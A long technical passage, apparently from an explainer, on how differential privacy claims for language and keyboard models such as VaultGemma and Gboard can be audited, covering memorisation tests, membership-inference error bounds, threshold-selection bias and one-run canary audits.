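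Anyone can run unlimited tests on VaultGemma's published weights, but the weights are only one draw from a randomized training process. What the tests can show also depends on the unit of privacy, which is a sequence of 1,024 tokens. According to Google's announcement of *VaultGemma*, if a fact appears in only one sequence, the model's answers will be statistically similar to those of a model that never saw it. If many sequences contain the fact, the model can generally supply it. Applying the stated guarantee once for each sequence that contains the fact gives a combined guarantee that weakens quickly as the number of sequences grows.

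| Sequences containing the same text | ε | δ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 5 | 10 | 3.8 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 7 | 14 | 2.1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 12 | 24 | 0.46 |
| 13 | 26 | above 1 |

At 13 sequences, the stated pair gives no protection. A fuller account of the noise would give a better limit, but Google does not publish the trade-off curve. The same arithmetic applies to one long document, because the program cuts it into separate sequences. A person whose writing fills 13 sequences, or about 13,000 tokens, gets no guarantee for that writing as a whole. Google says in its announcement that user-level privacy would be the better choice where developers can match data to users.

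Google ran its own memorisation test. It prompted the model with 50 tokens from each of about a million training samples, checked whether the model continued with the next 50, and found no matches. At 95% confidence, that puts the memorisation rate for such samples below about three in a million. A program that published each sequence with a probability of three in a million would exceed the claimed δ by a factor of 27,000 and could still have passed this test.

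In *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, Diwan, Wang and Alabi tested VaultGemma on 14,460 passages that it was more likely to have memorised because each appears at least five times in the Pile, a public collection of text. VaultGemma completed 7.6% of them exactly, compared with 10.9% for Gemma 2 2B, a model trained with a similar recipe but without differential privacy. Diwan and colleagues state that VaultGemma's guarantee does not cover such repeated text, so their result does not refute that guarantee.

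One example shows what refuting the privacy claim would require. Given the first half of a SHA-1 hash (a 40-character fingerprint of a file), VaultGemma correctly printed the second half, which is about as hard to guess as 80 coin flips. If exactly five training sequences had contained the hash, the claim would allow this with a probability of at most 3.8 × 10⁻⁷. The chance of any such success across all 14,460 passages would then be below 1%, so the hit would be strong evidence against the claim.

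If the training data contains 13 or more copies of the hash, the stated pair allows the model to print it every time. Five documents containing the hash, each repeated three times in the training mixture, would make 15 copies. Only someone with the training data can count the copies. If Google published the counts for the passages that VaultGemma completed, outsiders could look for passages that were both unpredictable and rare enough to contradict the claim.

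Diwan and colleagues also sent 200 prompts asking for contact details and found that two replies contained real people's information. They do not treat this as evidence of memorisation, because they could not check whether the details were in the training data.

### Keyboard models

Google's Gboard models have up to 10 million parameters and learn from text on people's phones. Their privacy guarantee covers everything one device contributes, which is closer to protecting a person than VaultGemma's sequence-level guarantee. Daly and colleagues compared a new English model with the one in production, using groups of 3.5 million devices. Typing speed and the rate at which people corrected suggestions were about the same for both models, while the privacy loss bound fell from 0.641 to 0.215.

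These figures are in zCDP, a form of concentrated differential privacy. A value of ρ means the Rényi divergence of each order λ is at most ρλ. For Gaussian noise, this corresponds to μ = √(2ρ), so μ is about 1.13 for the old model and 0.66 for the new one. At δ = 10⁻⁵, ε is about 5.1 for the old model and 2.7 for the new one.

As with pure differential privacy, no fixed number of runs can verify a claim stated in zCDP. The auditor would have to pick a δ, convert the zCDP claim to the weaker (ε, δ) claim it implies, and test that instead. At δ = 10⁻⁵, the test would require 10¹⁰ runs with three weeks of training each, as in the first row of the table of runs.

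A phone owner sees even less than a customer with API access, because the keyboard combines the language model's output with other software before it suggests a word. Daly and colleagues call the new guarantees externally verifiable, meaning that outsiders can inspect the published training program and that secure hardware restricts the data to that program. This is a different kind of evidence from what an auditor gets by querying the model.

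### Chat services

Neither of these reports makes a claim about a major chat service. One reason a provider might avoid private training is that it seems to reduce a model's performance. VaultGemma answered 11% of TriviaQA's general knowledge questions correctly, while Gemma 3 1B, a model of the same size trained without differential privacy, answered 40%. Google compares VaultGemma's overall performance to that of ordinary models from about five years earlier.

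Some AI services come with privacy promises that are easy to confuse with differential privacy. Daly and colleagues list Apple's Private Cloud Compute, Google's Private AI Compute and Meta's Private Processing, which run language models inside protected hardware. These systems keep users' requests confidential while the model processes them, but they do not limit what the model memorised in training.

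If a provider did claim to have trained a chat model with differential privacy, an auditor with unlimited API access would be in a worse position than VaultGemma's users. The auditor would have only one draw from the training algorithm, no weights, and possibly no word probabilities. The provider could also replace the model between two calls without telling anyone.

### What a claim has to state

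*Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), explains how to read such claims and is written for managers, engineers, policymakers and researchers. It gives the example of a software vendor who promises that nobody can re-identify a person in a database. The guidelines arrange the parts of a guarantee in a pyramid and describe common "privacy hazards". In its slides on the draft, NIST states that evaluating a guarantee requires considering all of its aspects.

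*Understanding NIST SP 800-226*, a guide from the compliance vendor Captain Compliance, notes that NIST's pyramid includes both the privacy parameters and the unit of privacy. Without the unit, an auditor does not know which datasets to compare. An ε of 2 for one sequence and an ε of 2 for everything on one phone are different claims, and an attack that refutes one may not refute the other.

For a trained model, an auditor also needs to know how neighbouring datasets differ, which stages of training the guarantee covers, and whether it applies only to the final weights or also to every intermediate version. VaultGemma's report provides most of this information. It gives the type of neighbouring dataset, the sampling method, the accounting software, the number of steps, the batch size and the noise level. It omits the exact number of sequences after sampling and packing, which is needed in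 privacy accounting to calculate how often each sequence takes part.

With that number, anyone could recompute ε without training a model. This would catch arithmetic mistakes but not coding mistakes. For example, VaultGemma's code builds each update from 64 rounds of partial gradients and adds independent noise in each round. The combined noise grows with the square root of the number of rounds, so each round needs one eighth of the total noise. If a programmer used one sixty-fourth instead, the update would have only an eighth of the intended noise, but the published settings would look the same.

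A provider that claims private prediction also has to state how many answers the guarantee covers, whether a repeated question gets the stored answer, and whether the limit applies to each customer or to all customers together. If the limit applies to each customer separately, two customers who pool their answers can learn more than the stated ε allows.

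## Auditing by training many models

Anyone who can run a developer's training program can test the developer's privacy claim directly. The auditor usually trains the same model hundreds of times with a canary in the data and hundreds of times without it, then measures how reliably an attacker can tell the two groups apart.

### From error rates to an audited ε

As before, the auditor scores each model by its error on the canary and guesses "member" when the error is below a threshold. A "member" guess is a false positive if the model was trained without the canary (on dataset D), and a "non-member" guess is a false negative if the model was trained with it (on D′). The auditor computes upper confidence bounds on the false positive and false negative rates and converts the two bounds into an audited ε.

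The bounds normally come from the Clopper–Pearson method, which uses the exact binomial distribution instead of a normal approximation. For an audit at 95% confidence, each bound is the error rate at which the attack would make as few mistakes as it did only 2.5% of the time. Each of the two bounds has a 2.5% chance of being wrong, so both are right at least 95% of the time.

The conversion applies the definition of differential privacy to the guess itself. Let FP and FN be the upper bounds on the false positive and false negative rates. The attack says "member" with probability at least 1 − FN on D′ and at most FP on D, so a private mechanism must satisfy 1 − FN ≤ e^ε · FP + δ. The guess "non-member" gives a second inequality, and the audited ε is the largest value that either one requires:

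audited ε = max{ln((1 − FN − δ)/FP), ln((1 − FP − δ)/FN), 0}.

In the 1,000-model example from the previous section, the attack made 25 false positives and 125 false negatives, out of 500 models each. The upper bounds on the false positive and false negative rates are 0.073 and 0.29. The "member" guesses give an ε of 2.3 and the "non-member" guesses give 1.2, so the audited ε is the larger value, 2.3.

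Jagielski, Ullman and Oprea (2020), in *Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning*, prove for δ = 0 that the audited ε is a valid lower bound on the true ε, at the stated confidence, for any mechanism, pair of datasets and attack fixed in advance. A poor attack makes the bound too low to be useful but does not invalidate it.

### The most that a perfect attack can show

Even an attack that makes no errors cannot show an arbitrarily large ε, because a few hundred correct guesses do not prove that its error rate is zero. With no errors in n models, the Clopper–Pearson upper bound on the error rate at 95% confidence is 1 − 0.025^(1/n). For n = 500 that is 0.0074, so the largest ε the audit can show is ln(0.9926/0.0074), or about 4.9. This maximum falls to 4.54 at the 99% confidence that Jagielski and colleagues used, and to 3.7 at 99.999%, which Annamalai and colleagues mention as a level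 for critical applications.

The ceiling rises only with the logarithm of the number of models, so each further unit of ε takes about 2.7 times as many.

| ε to be shown | Models per side, perfect attack, 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 1 | 12 |
| 2 | 30 |
| 4 | 204 |
| 8 | 11,000 |
| 10 | 81,000 |

When the violation is large, an auditor therefore needs fewer models to refute a stronger claim (a smaller ε). If a bug removed the noise and the canary was then always detectable, 60 models would be enough to refute a claimed ε of 2, while refuting a claimed ε of 10 would take about 162,000.

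Imperfect attacks do much worse. Modi and colleagues consider an attack that flags the canary as a member in 11 of the models trained with it and in one of those trained without it. The raw ratio suggests an ε of 2.4, but because the counts are so small, the Clopper–Pearson bounds reduce the audited ε to zero, whether the auditor trained 1,000 models per side or 10,000.

A correctly implemented mechanism with an ε of 10 also prevents a perfect attack. For example, a Gaussian mechanism with μ = 2 has an ε of almost exactly 10 at δ = 10⁻⁵. The best attack with equal false positive and false negative rates is wrong 16% of the time, so the formula gives only ln(0.84/0.16), or 1.7, however many models the auditor trains. To get 10, the auditor needs a threshold so strict that the attack detects the canary in only three in 100,000 models trained with it and falsely detects it in one in a billion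 trained without it. Confirming such a low false positive rate takes billions of models.

In *Bayesian Estimation of Differential Privacy* (2023), Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues get larger values from the same number of models by starting from a prior distribution over the error rates. In *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2023), Nasr, Hayes and colleagues confirm that this saves many training runs, but say it is unclear how the method's numerical approximation yields a statistically sound lower bound.

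### Getting past the ceiling with a Gaussian curve

Nasr and colleagues found a much larger saving. An (ε, δ) guarantee with a small δ depends on outcomes that hardly ever occur, which is why the direct formula needs so many models. But someone who knows that a quantity follows a normal distribution can estimate its mean and variance from a few samples and calculate the tails without ever observing them. The noise in DP-SGD is Gaussian, so they assume that the trade-off function is the Gaussian curve for some μ, and use the two error bounds to find it:

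μ = Φ⁻¹(1 − FP) − Φ⁻¹(FN).

The formula for δ(ε) given earlier for μ-GDP then converts μ into an ε at the chosen δ.

With the bounds of 0.073 and 0.29 from the example, μ is 1.45 + 0.55 = 2.0, and the audited ε at δ = 10⁻⁵ is 10. The direct formula gave an ε of 2.3 for the same 1,000 models. A perfect attack on 500 models per side would give a μ of 4.9 and an ε of about 32, while the direct formula can give an ε of at most 4.9.

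In an experiment where the attacker saw every training update, Nasr and colleagues needed 100 million observations for the direct formula to come close to the claimed ε, while the Gaussian conversion came close with 1,000.

### When the curve is not Gaussian

Suppose a mechanism outputs one bit, which is 1 with probability 0.75 if the canary is in the data and 0.05 if it is not. Its true ε is ln(0.75/0.05), or 2.7, with δ = 0. An auditor who runs it 500 times on each dataset would typically see the error counts in the example. The direct formula gives 2.3, which is a correct lower bound. The Gaussian conversion gives 10, which would lead the auditor to reject a true claim of ε = 3.

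The μ is still valid here. The attack's error rates fall below the Gaussian curve for any smaller μ, so the mechanism cannot satisfy μ-GDP with a smaller μ, whatever its true curve looks like. The auditor introduces the error when converting μ into an ε at a tiny δ, because the conversion assumes the mechanism leaks as much in the unobserved tails as a Gaussian mechanism would.

The assumption can fail for DP-SGD too. In a counterexample from Modi and colleagues, the mechanism uses a single record with probability one half, then adds Gaussian noise with variance 1. The output is normal with mean 0 if the record is absent from the dataset, and an even mixture of normals with means 0 and 1 if it is present. No Gaussian curve fits this pair, so the implied μ depends on the attacker's threshold. Thresholds of −1, 0.5 and 3 imply a μ of 0.34, 0.50 and 0.74, which convert to an ε of 1.3, 2.0 and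 3.1 at δ = 10⁻⁵. The true ε is 3.5, so the conversion underestimates it at all three thresholds.

The same mixture arises without sampling when an auditor sees only the last of several outputs. In a second example from Modi and colleagues, the random result of a first step determines whether the next step uses the record. Auditors often defend the Gaussian conversion with a theorem that many small private steps add up to a nearly Gaussian curve. That theorem assumes the attacker sees the result of every step, so it does not cover audits of a final model.

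The assumption is often close to the truth for a program that does run DP-SGD, as Gomez and colleagues found for the settings they examined. An auditor who suspects that the program does something else cannot rely on the assumption. If the developer has published the noise level, sampling rate and number of steps, as Google did for VaultGemma, the auditor can instead calculate the exact claimed curve and check whether the attack's error bounds fall below it. Bounds below the curve would show that the program doesn't follow its published settings, although it might still satisfy the stated ε and δ.

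### How attacks came closer to the claimed ε

Jagielski and colleagues ran the first audits of this kind on DP-SGD. Their main obstacle was clipping, the step in DP-SGD that shrinks large gradients. A standard way to plant a detectable record is to put a white square in the corner of an image and give it a chosen label, but this attack relies on large gradients. On Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small clothing pictures, it gave an audited ε of at most 0.11 even when they clipped the gradients and added no noise.

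Their own canary points in the direction in which the training images vary least, so its gradient stands out from the others even after clipping. They inserted one, two, four or eight copies and divided the resulting ε by the number of copies. For each audit, they trained 500 models per side to choose the threshold and another 500 per side to estimate the error rates. On Purchase-100, a set of shopping records, the audited ε was 0.46 for a claimed ε of 4, compared with 0.04 for ordinary membership inference.

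They also varied how the models were initialized. The table shows their results for a small network trained to classify images as T-shirts or trousers, with a clipping bound of 1.

| Claimed ε | Audited ε, same starting weights every time | Audited ε, standard random starting weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 0.37 | 0.17 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.20 |
| 8 | 1.85 | 0.25 |
| 16 | 2.16 | 0.27 |
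| none (no noise) | 4.54 | 0.42 |

In the last row the program adds no noise, so no finite ε can be proved. With fixed starting weights, the attack was never wrong and the audited ε reached the ceiling. With random starting weights, the audited ε was 0.42, which could be mistaken for strong privacy. Random starting weights may give some real protection, but the privacy proof does not account for it, and an auditor cannot tell how much of the low ε comes from that protection and how much from a weak attack.

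In these results, the claimed ε values were roughly four to eight times the best audited ones. Either the proofs were too pessimistic or the attacks were too weak. In 2021, Nasr and others tested this by giving the attacker every power that the proof allows. They trained on either an empty dataset or a single record, and the attacker saw every update. The audited ε came close to the claimed one, which showed that the proof is nearly exact in the worst case. But the audit took thousands of training runs, and its datasets were too small to train a useful model.

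The 2023 audit by Nasr and colleagues used ordinary datasets and only two training runs. At each step the auditor inserts a canary gradient, which is zero in every coordinate except one, where it has the maximum length that clipping allows. The score is the dot product of the noisy gradient sum with the canary gradient. After rescaling, the score follows a normal distribution with mean 0 if the canary is absent and mean 1 if it is present. Telling these two distributions apart is the problem that defines μ-GDP. Every step supplies a pair of scores, so one long training run can replace hundreds of short ones.

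This audit measures the noise in individual steps and relies on the composition theorem for the rest. Nasr and colleagues also put the canary into every batch in most of their experiments, so those experiments don't test random sampling. A program with the right noise but faulty sampling could therefore pass.

### Audits that see only the final model

For several years, auditors who had only the finished model measured far lower values than those who saw every update. In *Nearly Tight Black-Box Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning*, Annamalai and De Cristofaro (2024) closed much of the gap by choosing the starting weights. The privacy proof for DP-SGD holds for any starting weights, so an auditor may pick those that make the canary easiest to detect.

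At a claimed ε of 10, they report an audited ε of 7.21 on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and 6.95 on CIFAR-10, each with 1,000 training records. On the full datasets, the values fell to 6.48 and 4.96. They also ran an experiment in which they retrained only the last layer of an image classifier. Dorseuil and colleagues repeated that experiment with the original method, using 25,000 images, 20 training steps and 500 models per side, and got an audited ε of 9.14.

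*Tighter Privacy Auditing of DP-SGD in the Hidden State Threat Model* (Cebere, Bellet and Papernot, 2025) also shows the attacker only the starting and final weights, but lets the attacker insert a crafted gradient during training. In the version that Dorseuil and colleagues reproduced, a small network trains for 250 steps on housing data, and the crafted gradient pushes a single weight at every step. The score is how far that weight moves by the end of training. With 5,000 training runs, about half of them containing the gradient, the original method gives an audited ε of 7.11 for a claimed 8 and 20.02 for a claimed 24.

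Both audits use the Gaussian conversion, and their highest ε values depend on it. The direct formula cannot give an ε above 4.9 with 500 models per side, or above 6.5 with 2,500. A direct audit would need about 1.8 billion models per side to show an ε of 20.

Given these results, better proofs are unlikely to lower the claimed ε of DP-SGD much for an attacker who sees only the final model but can choose the starting weights or insert gradients. They are weaker evidence about ordinary training. Modi and colleagues planted a blank image in MNIST and started every run from the same ordinary weights. They got an audited ε of about 4 for a claimed 10, even with the statistical methods most favourable to the attack.

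### Choosing the threshold on the same scores

An auditor with 500 scores per side can place the threshold in up to 1,000 positions. At some of these, the attack will by chance make fewer errors than its true error rates predict. If the auditor tries every position and reports the largest audited ε, that value is partly due to chance, and the stated confidence no longer applies.

Jagielski and colleagues trained separate models to choose the threshold, but many later audits chose it using the same scores from which they computed the bound. Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that such a bound is "technically not valid", but note that the practice had become common. Some auditors justified it by pointing out that every threshold gives the same μ if the curve is Gaussian. Dorseuil and colleagues reply that this is true of the exact error rates, but that the μ estimated from a finite sample varies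 with the threshold.

They measured the effect by simulating scores from a Gaussian mechanism with a known μ, so they could tell when an audit returned a value above the true one. Such a result would falsely accuse an honest developer whose claim is exact, and at 95% confidence it should occur in at most 5% of audits. Training more models makes the overshoot smaller but more frequent. With μ = 2 and 10,000 audits in each setting, auditors who picked the best threshold exceeded the true value in 1.8% of audits with 100 scores per side, 8.9% with 1,000 and 19.4% with 10,000.

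Dorseuil and colleagues compare several valid alternatives:

- **Holdout.** Choose the threshold on one part of the models and compute the bounds on the rest.
- **Union bound.** Fix a list of m thresholds in advance and allow each one only 1/m of the permitted error. The auditor may then report the best.
- **Uniform margin.** Add the same safety margin to the error rates at every threshold, using the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality. For 500 models per side at 95% confidence, the margin is 0.061.
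- **Five-fold selection.** Split the scores into five parts, choose a threshold on each part in turn and compute the bound on the other four. Each of the five bounds gets one fifth of the permitted error, and the auditor reports the largest.

In the simulations, all of these exceeded the true value in fewer than 0.5% of audits. They are more conservative than necessary, so part of any drop in the audited ε comes from that conservatism rather than from removing the bias.

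The next table gives their recalculated values, averaged over 16 repetitions. The last column uses whichever valid method had the highest average.

| Audit | Claimed ε | Audited ε, original method | Audited ε, best valid method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jagielski and colleagues | 1 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| | 8 | 0.94 | 1.10 |
| Nasr and colleagues, every update visible | 1 | 0.54 | 0.04 |
| | 8 | 6.83 | 5.38 |
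| Annamalai and De Cristofaro, last layer only | 1 | 0.63 | 0.16 |
| | 4 | 3.47 | 2.74 |
| | 10 | 9.14 | 8.06 |
| Cebere and colleagues | 1 | 0.72 | 0.49 |
| | 8 | 7.11 | 6.60 |
| | 24 | 20.02 | 18.94 |

The values for Jagielski and colleagues rose because their method was already valid but used only half the models for the final estimate. For the other audits, the correction matters most when the claimed privacy is strong. At a claimed ε of 1, the final-model audit's estimate falls from 0.63 to 0.16, so the audit detects almost no leakage. At a claimed ε of 10, the estimate falls only from 9.14 to 8.06.

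Even the last column slightly overstates what the audits show. Dorseuil and colleagues warn that an auditor must choose the method before seeing the scores, since reporting the best of several valid bounds is another form of selection. For the last-layer audit, the uniform margin gives 0.16 and 7.70 at claimed values of 1 and 10, and five-fold selection gives 0.09 and 8.06. The table uses the higher value in each case, so no single method gives both. The corrected values also use the Gaussian conversion, except for those of Jagielski and colleagues.

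Jagielski and colleagues also selected among results, though on a smaller scale. They tried four different numbers of canary copies and reported the best result. If each of the four bounds has 99% confidence, the chance that all four hold is only guaranteed to be at least 96%.

Modi and colleagues trained 1,000 models on MNIST at a claimed ε of 10, half of them with the blank canary. They analysed the same models in several ways and showed how much the choice of statistical method alone can change the result.

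| Threshold | Gaussian conversion | Direct formula |
|---|---|---|
| Best threshold on the same models | 4.01 | 1.44 |
| Threshold chosen on half the models, bounds from the rest | 2.31 | 0.89 |

Only the 0.89 is a valid lower bound without an assumption about the mechanism. With 400 models, the corresponding values ranged from 3.71 down to 0.18. Unless the auditor explains how they chose the threshold and converted the error rates, a reader cannot tell which of these values an audited ε is comparable to.

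### Which of these audits an outsider could run

These audits all require the auditor to start new training runs and control some part of them, so none of the audits works on a finished model.

| Audit | What the auditor controls | What the auditor sees | Training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jagielski and colleagues | training data | final model's output on the canary | 2,000 |
| Nasr and colleagues | gradients at each step | every update | 2 |
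| Annamalai and De Cristofaro, last layer only | training data and starting weights | final model's error on the canary | 1,000 |
| Cebere and colleagues | gradients at each step | starting and final weights | 5,000 |

In Annamalai and De Cristofaro's audit, "black-box" describes only what the attacker sees after training. A customer with API access could compute the score if the service returned probabilities, but could not set the starting weights or have the provider train 1,000 models.

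If the developer publishes the training program, an outsider can run all four audits on a copy. The outsider can use public images instead of the private training data, because a violation on any pair of neighbouring datasets refutes the claim. At VaultGemma's full size, 1,000 runs would take about 3 × 10²⁶ operations, so the outsider would have to test the code on smaller models or use a one-run audit, which plants many canaries in a single model. The result would apply to the outsider's copy and would not show whether the developer used the same program to train the released model.

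A service that privately fine-tunes models on data its customers upload would be easier to test. A customer could run the audit by Jagielski and colleagues just by uploading invented data with and without a canary and querying each returned model. Since the customer has no reason to trust the service's code, only the direct formula would give a sound ε. A perfect attack needs 60 fine-tuning jobs, plus a few more to choose the threshold, to expose a service that claims an ε of 2 but adds no noise. If the service claims an ε of 8, the same attack needs 22,000 jobs.

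## Auditing from one training run or none

A customer who tests a fine-tuning service's claim of ε = 8 with a single canary needs 22,000 jobs, but one job can be enough if the customer plants thousands of canaries in it. *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run* (Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski, 2023) turned this idea into a guessing game with a provable bound.

### The guessing game

1. The auditor prepares m canaries and flips a fair coin for each. On heads the canary goes into the training data, and on tails it stays out.
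2. The developer trains one model on the ordinary data and the chosen canaries.
3. The auditor gives every canary a score, such as how far the model's error on it fell during training.
4. The auditor guesses "in" for the highest scores and "out" for the lowest, and abstains on the rest.
5. The auditor counts how many of the r guesses are correct.

One run is enough because each canary has its own pair of neighbouring datasets, one with it and one without it. The coin flips that determine which canaries are included supply the randomness that would otherwise come from repeated training.

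The bound for pure differential privacy follows from Bayes' rule. Before training, each canary has a one-half chance of being in the data. Whatever model comes out, it is at most e^ε times as likely with the canary as without it, so a guess about that canary is right with probability at most e^ε/(1 + e^ε). This limit holds however the other coins fell. The chance of v or more correct guesses is therefore at most the chance of v or more heads in r flips of a coin that lands heads with that probability:

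Pr[at least v correct out of r] ≤ Pr[Binomial(r, e^ε/(1 + e^ε)) ≥ v].

Randomised response, applied separately to each coin flip, reaches this limit exactly, so nobody can improve the bound without assuming more about the mechanism.

Suppose the auditor makes 100 guesses and all are correct. At 95% confidence, the audited ε is the value at which this would happen 5% of the time. Solving (e^ε/(1 + e^ε))^100 = 0.05 gives a success probability of 0.9705 per guess, and ε = ln(0.9705/0.0295), or about 3.5. The audited ε is 1.6 if 90 of 100 guesses are correct, and 5.8 if all of 1,000 are.

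Abstaining helps because a few confident guesses can be better evidence than many weak ones. An auditor who guesses on all 1,000 canaries and gets 600 right can show an ε of only 0.3. If 90 of the 100 most confident guesses are right, an auditor who makes only those 100 can show an ε of 1.6. The auditor has to fix the number of guesses before seeing the results, for the same reason as with thresholds.

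When δ is above zero, the rare failures it allows could expose many canaries in the same run, so Steinke and colleagues add a term to the bound. The term is at most 2mδ, where m is the number of canaries, including those on which the auditor abstained. With 100 canaries, 100 guesses and δ = 10⁻⁵, it adds only about 0.0004 to the 5% error probability. If the same 100 correct guesses came from 100,000 canaries, they would show only that ε is at least about 0.8. For the fine-tuning service, refuting a claim of ε = 8 takes about 9,000 guesses, all correct, if δ = 0 and about 13,000 if δ = 10⁻⁵.

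### What a single run misses

Repeated training with the right pair of datasets eventually reveals the true ε of any mechanism, but one-run auditing can fail to, even with the best possible canaries and guesses. Keinan, Shenfeld and Ligett prove this limitation in *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?* with three algorithms that have no finite ε. A one-run auditor does little better than random guessing on all three.

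One algorithm publishes a record chosen at random from its dataset. The auditor can be certain that this record was in the dataset but learns nothing about the others. One correct guess is weak evidence, because a random guess would be right half the time, and any further guesses are no better than chance. The published record loses all its privacy, but too few records are exposed for the auditor to gather strong evidence.

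Another algorithm publishes its whole dataset with probability p and otherwise publishes nothing. The best auditor correctly guesses whether an example was in the dataset with probability 1/2 + p/2. At p = 0.01 that is 50.5%, and in 99 runs out of 100 the auditor sees an empty output. Every audit limited to a few runs can miss a rare failure like this.

The last algorithm takes a list of zeros and ones and publishes only whether the number of ones is odd or even. Differential privacy has to hold against someone who knows every entry but one, and that person can work out the missing entry exactly. A one-run auditor has randomised all the entries, so the auditor learns nothing about any single entry from the published bit. Keinan and colleagues call this interference, a term adapted from Xiang and colleagues, and consider it a major obstacle to auditing DP-SGD, which adds the gradients of many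 examples together.

They also prove that these are the only three gaps. One-run auditing approaches the true ε if the mechanism reaches its worst privacy loss often enough and the auditor can isolate that loss for each record. Randomised response applied separately to each record meets both conditions. They prove these results for pure differential privacy and expect the same limits to matter when δ is positive.

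In *Privacy Audit as Bits Transmission*, Xiang and colleagues (2025) treat the coin flips as a message that the auditor tries to read through a noisy channel. They point out that Steinke and colleagues' method does not reach the true ε even for the plain Gaussian mechanism, however carefully the auditor tunes it. Since extra canaries add little to the cost of a training run, they also ask whether planting enough of them could make the bound as reliable as the auditor likes.

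The shortfall can be large. With μ = 1, the mechanism has an ε of 4.4 at δ = 10⁻⁵, but an auditor who guesses on every canary is right 69% of the time, which corresponds to an ε of 0.8. To show an ε of 4.4, the auditor would have to guess only when about 98.8% sure, and about one canary in 20,000 has a score that justifies that much confidence. Collecting 100 such guesses would take two million canaries, and with that many, the extra term for δ makes the bound useless.

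### Results on DP-SGD

Steinke and colleagues used 5,000 canaries to audit an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10. The auditor could see every update and insert the same kind of one-coordinate gradients that Nasr and colleagues used. Each canary had a different coordinate, which kept interference low. At a claimed ε of 4, they reported an audited ε of 1.8. The canaries reduced the model's accuracy by less than 5%. Adding more canaries raised the audited ε at first, but the gains shrank. The number of ordinary training images did not affect the audited ε.

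Mahloujifar, Melis and Chaudhuri got tighter results from the same kind of experiment by testing the number of correct guesses against a whole trade-off function instead of a single (ε, δ) pair. *Enhancing One-run Privacy Auditing with Quantile Regression-Based Membership Inference* (2025) describes their version of the game, in which the canaries come in sets of K and the auditor guesses which member of each set was used in training. A random guess is correct with probability 1/K.

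Both groups tried several numbers of guesses and reported the best result, which overstates the audited ε. In October 2026, Dorseuil and colleagues repeated the two audits on the same training runs, with 5,000 canaries each, and recalculated the results. The table gives averages over 16 repetitions, and the corrected columns use whichever valid method had the highest average.

| Claimed ε | Steinke and colleagues, original method | Corrected | Mahloujifar and colleagues, original method | Corrected |
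|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.36 | 0.70 | 0.47 |
| 2 | 1.13 | 0.85 | 1.44 | 1.06 |
| 4 | 2.04 | 1.67 | 2.69 | 2.13 |
| 8 | 3.57 | 3.09 | 5.18 | 4.39 |

The corrected values are between about a third and just over half of the claimed ones. A program whose true ε was twice the claimed value could easily pass either audit. The uniform safety margin that works for repeated training does not apply here because all the scores come from one model and are correlated.

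Agrawal, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Let's Ask Gauss*, stop guessing altogether. Turning a score into "in" or "out" discards how high or low it was, so they work with the scores themselves. For each canary they project every noisy update onto the canary's gradient, add up the T projections and divide by √T. If a step samples the canary with probability q, clips it to length C and adds noise with standard deviation s in each coordinate, then

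- without the canary, the score is normal with mean 0 and variance s²;
- with the canary, it is approximately normal with mean √T·qC and variance s² + q(1 − q)C².

The auditor estimates the two means and variances from the scores and draws a confidence region around the estimates. Each pair of normal distributions in the region implies a value of ε at the chosen δ, and the auditor reports the smallest of these values.

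With the DP-SGD settings used earlier (10,000 steps, q = 0.01, C = 1 and s = 4), the two means are 0 and 1 and both standard deviations are about 4, so the distributions are about a quarter of a standard deviation apart. An auditor who guesses on all 5,000 canaries is right 55% of the time and shows an ε of about 0.15. If the auditor instead compares the two average scores and assumes the scores are Gaussian with the known spread, they can use the same canaries to show a μ of at least 0.20, which corresponds to an ε of about 0.7 at δ = 10⁻⁵.

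Agrawal and colleagues report an audited ε of about 6.7 on CIFAR-10, 84% of the claimed 8. They report about 4.7 for Mahloujifar and colleagues' method and about 3.3 for Steinke and colleagues'. Agrawal and colleagues also found privacy violations that both older methods missed.

The formulas are exact only if the canary's gradient has length C at every step and the other records' gradients have no component along it. A canary with a single nonzero coordinate meets the first condition by construction, and Agrawal and colleagues checked the second in their experiments. They also show that the error from treating the sum as normal was a thousand times smaller than δ for their settings. But a leak outside the canary's direction would not change these scores, and the auditor needs to see every update.

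One-run audits have been much weaker when the auditor has only the final model. Liu and Xiong (2025), in *UniAud*, attribute this partly to canaries influencing one another's scores, and partly to training a useful model and a detectable set of canaries at the same time. They instead train the model on a separate set of synthetic canaries, built to be unrelated to one another, using an artificial matching task that encodes whether each canary was in the data. The auditor judges each canary by comparing the model's answers about it, without ranking it against the others. They report that one such run matches audits that use thousands of runs, for both images and text. Because the run uses its own data and its own task, it tests the training code but provides no evidence about a model that the developer has already released. They also built a version that trains the canary task alongside the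 main one, which makes the model slightly less useful.

### How much an attacker has to know

A person who designs the canaries knows exactly what an absent canary looks like, but an outsider who tests real records has to learn what is typical from reference records (other samples from the same population).

*The Sample Complexity of Membership Inference and Privacy Auditing* (Haghifam, Smith and Ullman, 2025) studies how many reference records a membership inference attack needs. The paper considers a mechanism that adds noise to the average of n records and publishes the result. Each record is a list of d numbers drawn from a Gaussian distribution, and the noise is ρ times as large as the natural spread of the data. The attacker sees the noisy average and one candidate record. An attacker who knows the distribution perfectly can beat random guessing once d is on the order of n + n²ρ². Haghifam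 and colleagues prove that an attacker who has to learn the distribution from reference records needs at least on the order of n + n²ρ² of them, even to do slightly better than chance.

With n = 10,000 and ρ = 0.1, that is about a million reference records, a hundred times the size of the training set. An attacker who already knew how the d numbers vary together, and lacked only their averages, would need about a hundred records. Ignoring constant factors, the attacker's prior knowledge can therefore change the number of records needed by a factor of 10,000.

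Practical attacks on neural networks use at most a few times n reference records, and only to set the threshold for a fixed score, so more data would not improve the attacks. Haghifam and colleagues conclude that audits built on these attacks may underestimate what a better-informed attacker could find. Their theorem is about averages, and nobody has proved the same for neural networks. If something similar held for VaultGemma, whose corpus has about 12.7 billion sequences, even the smaller term, n, would be more records than most outsiders could obtain.

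### Auditing a model that already exists

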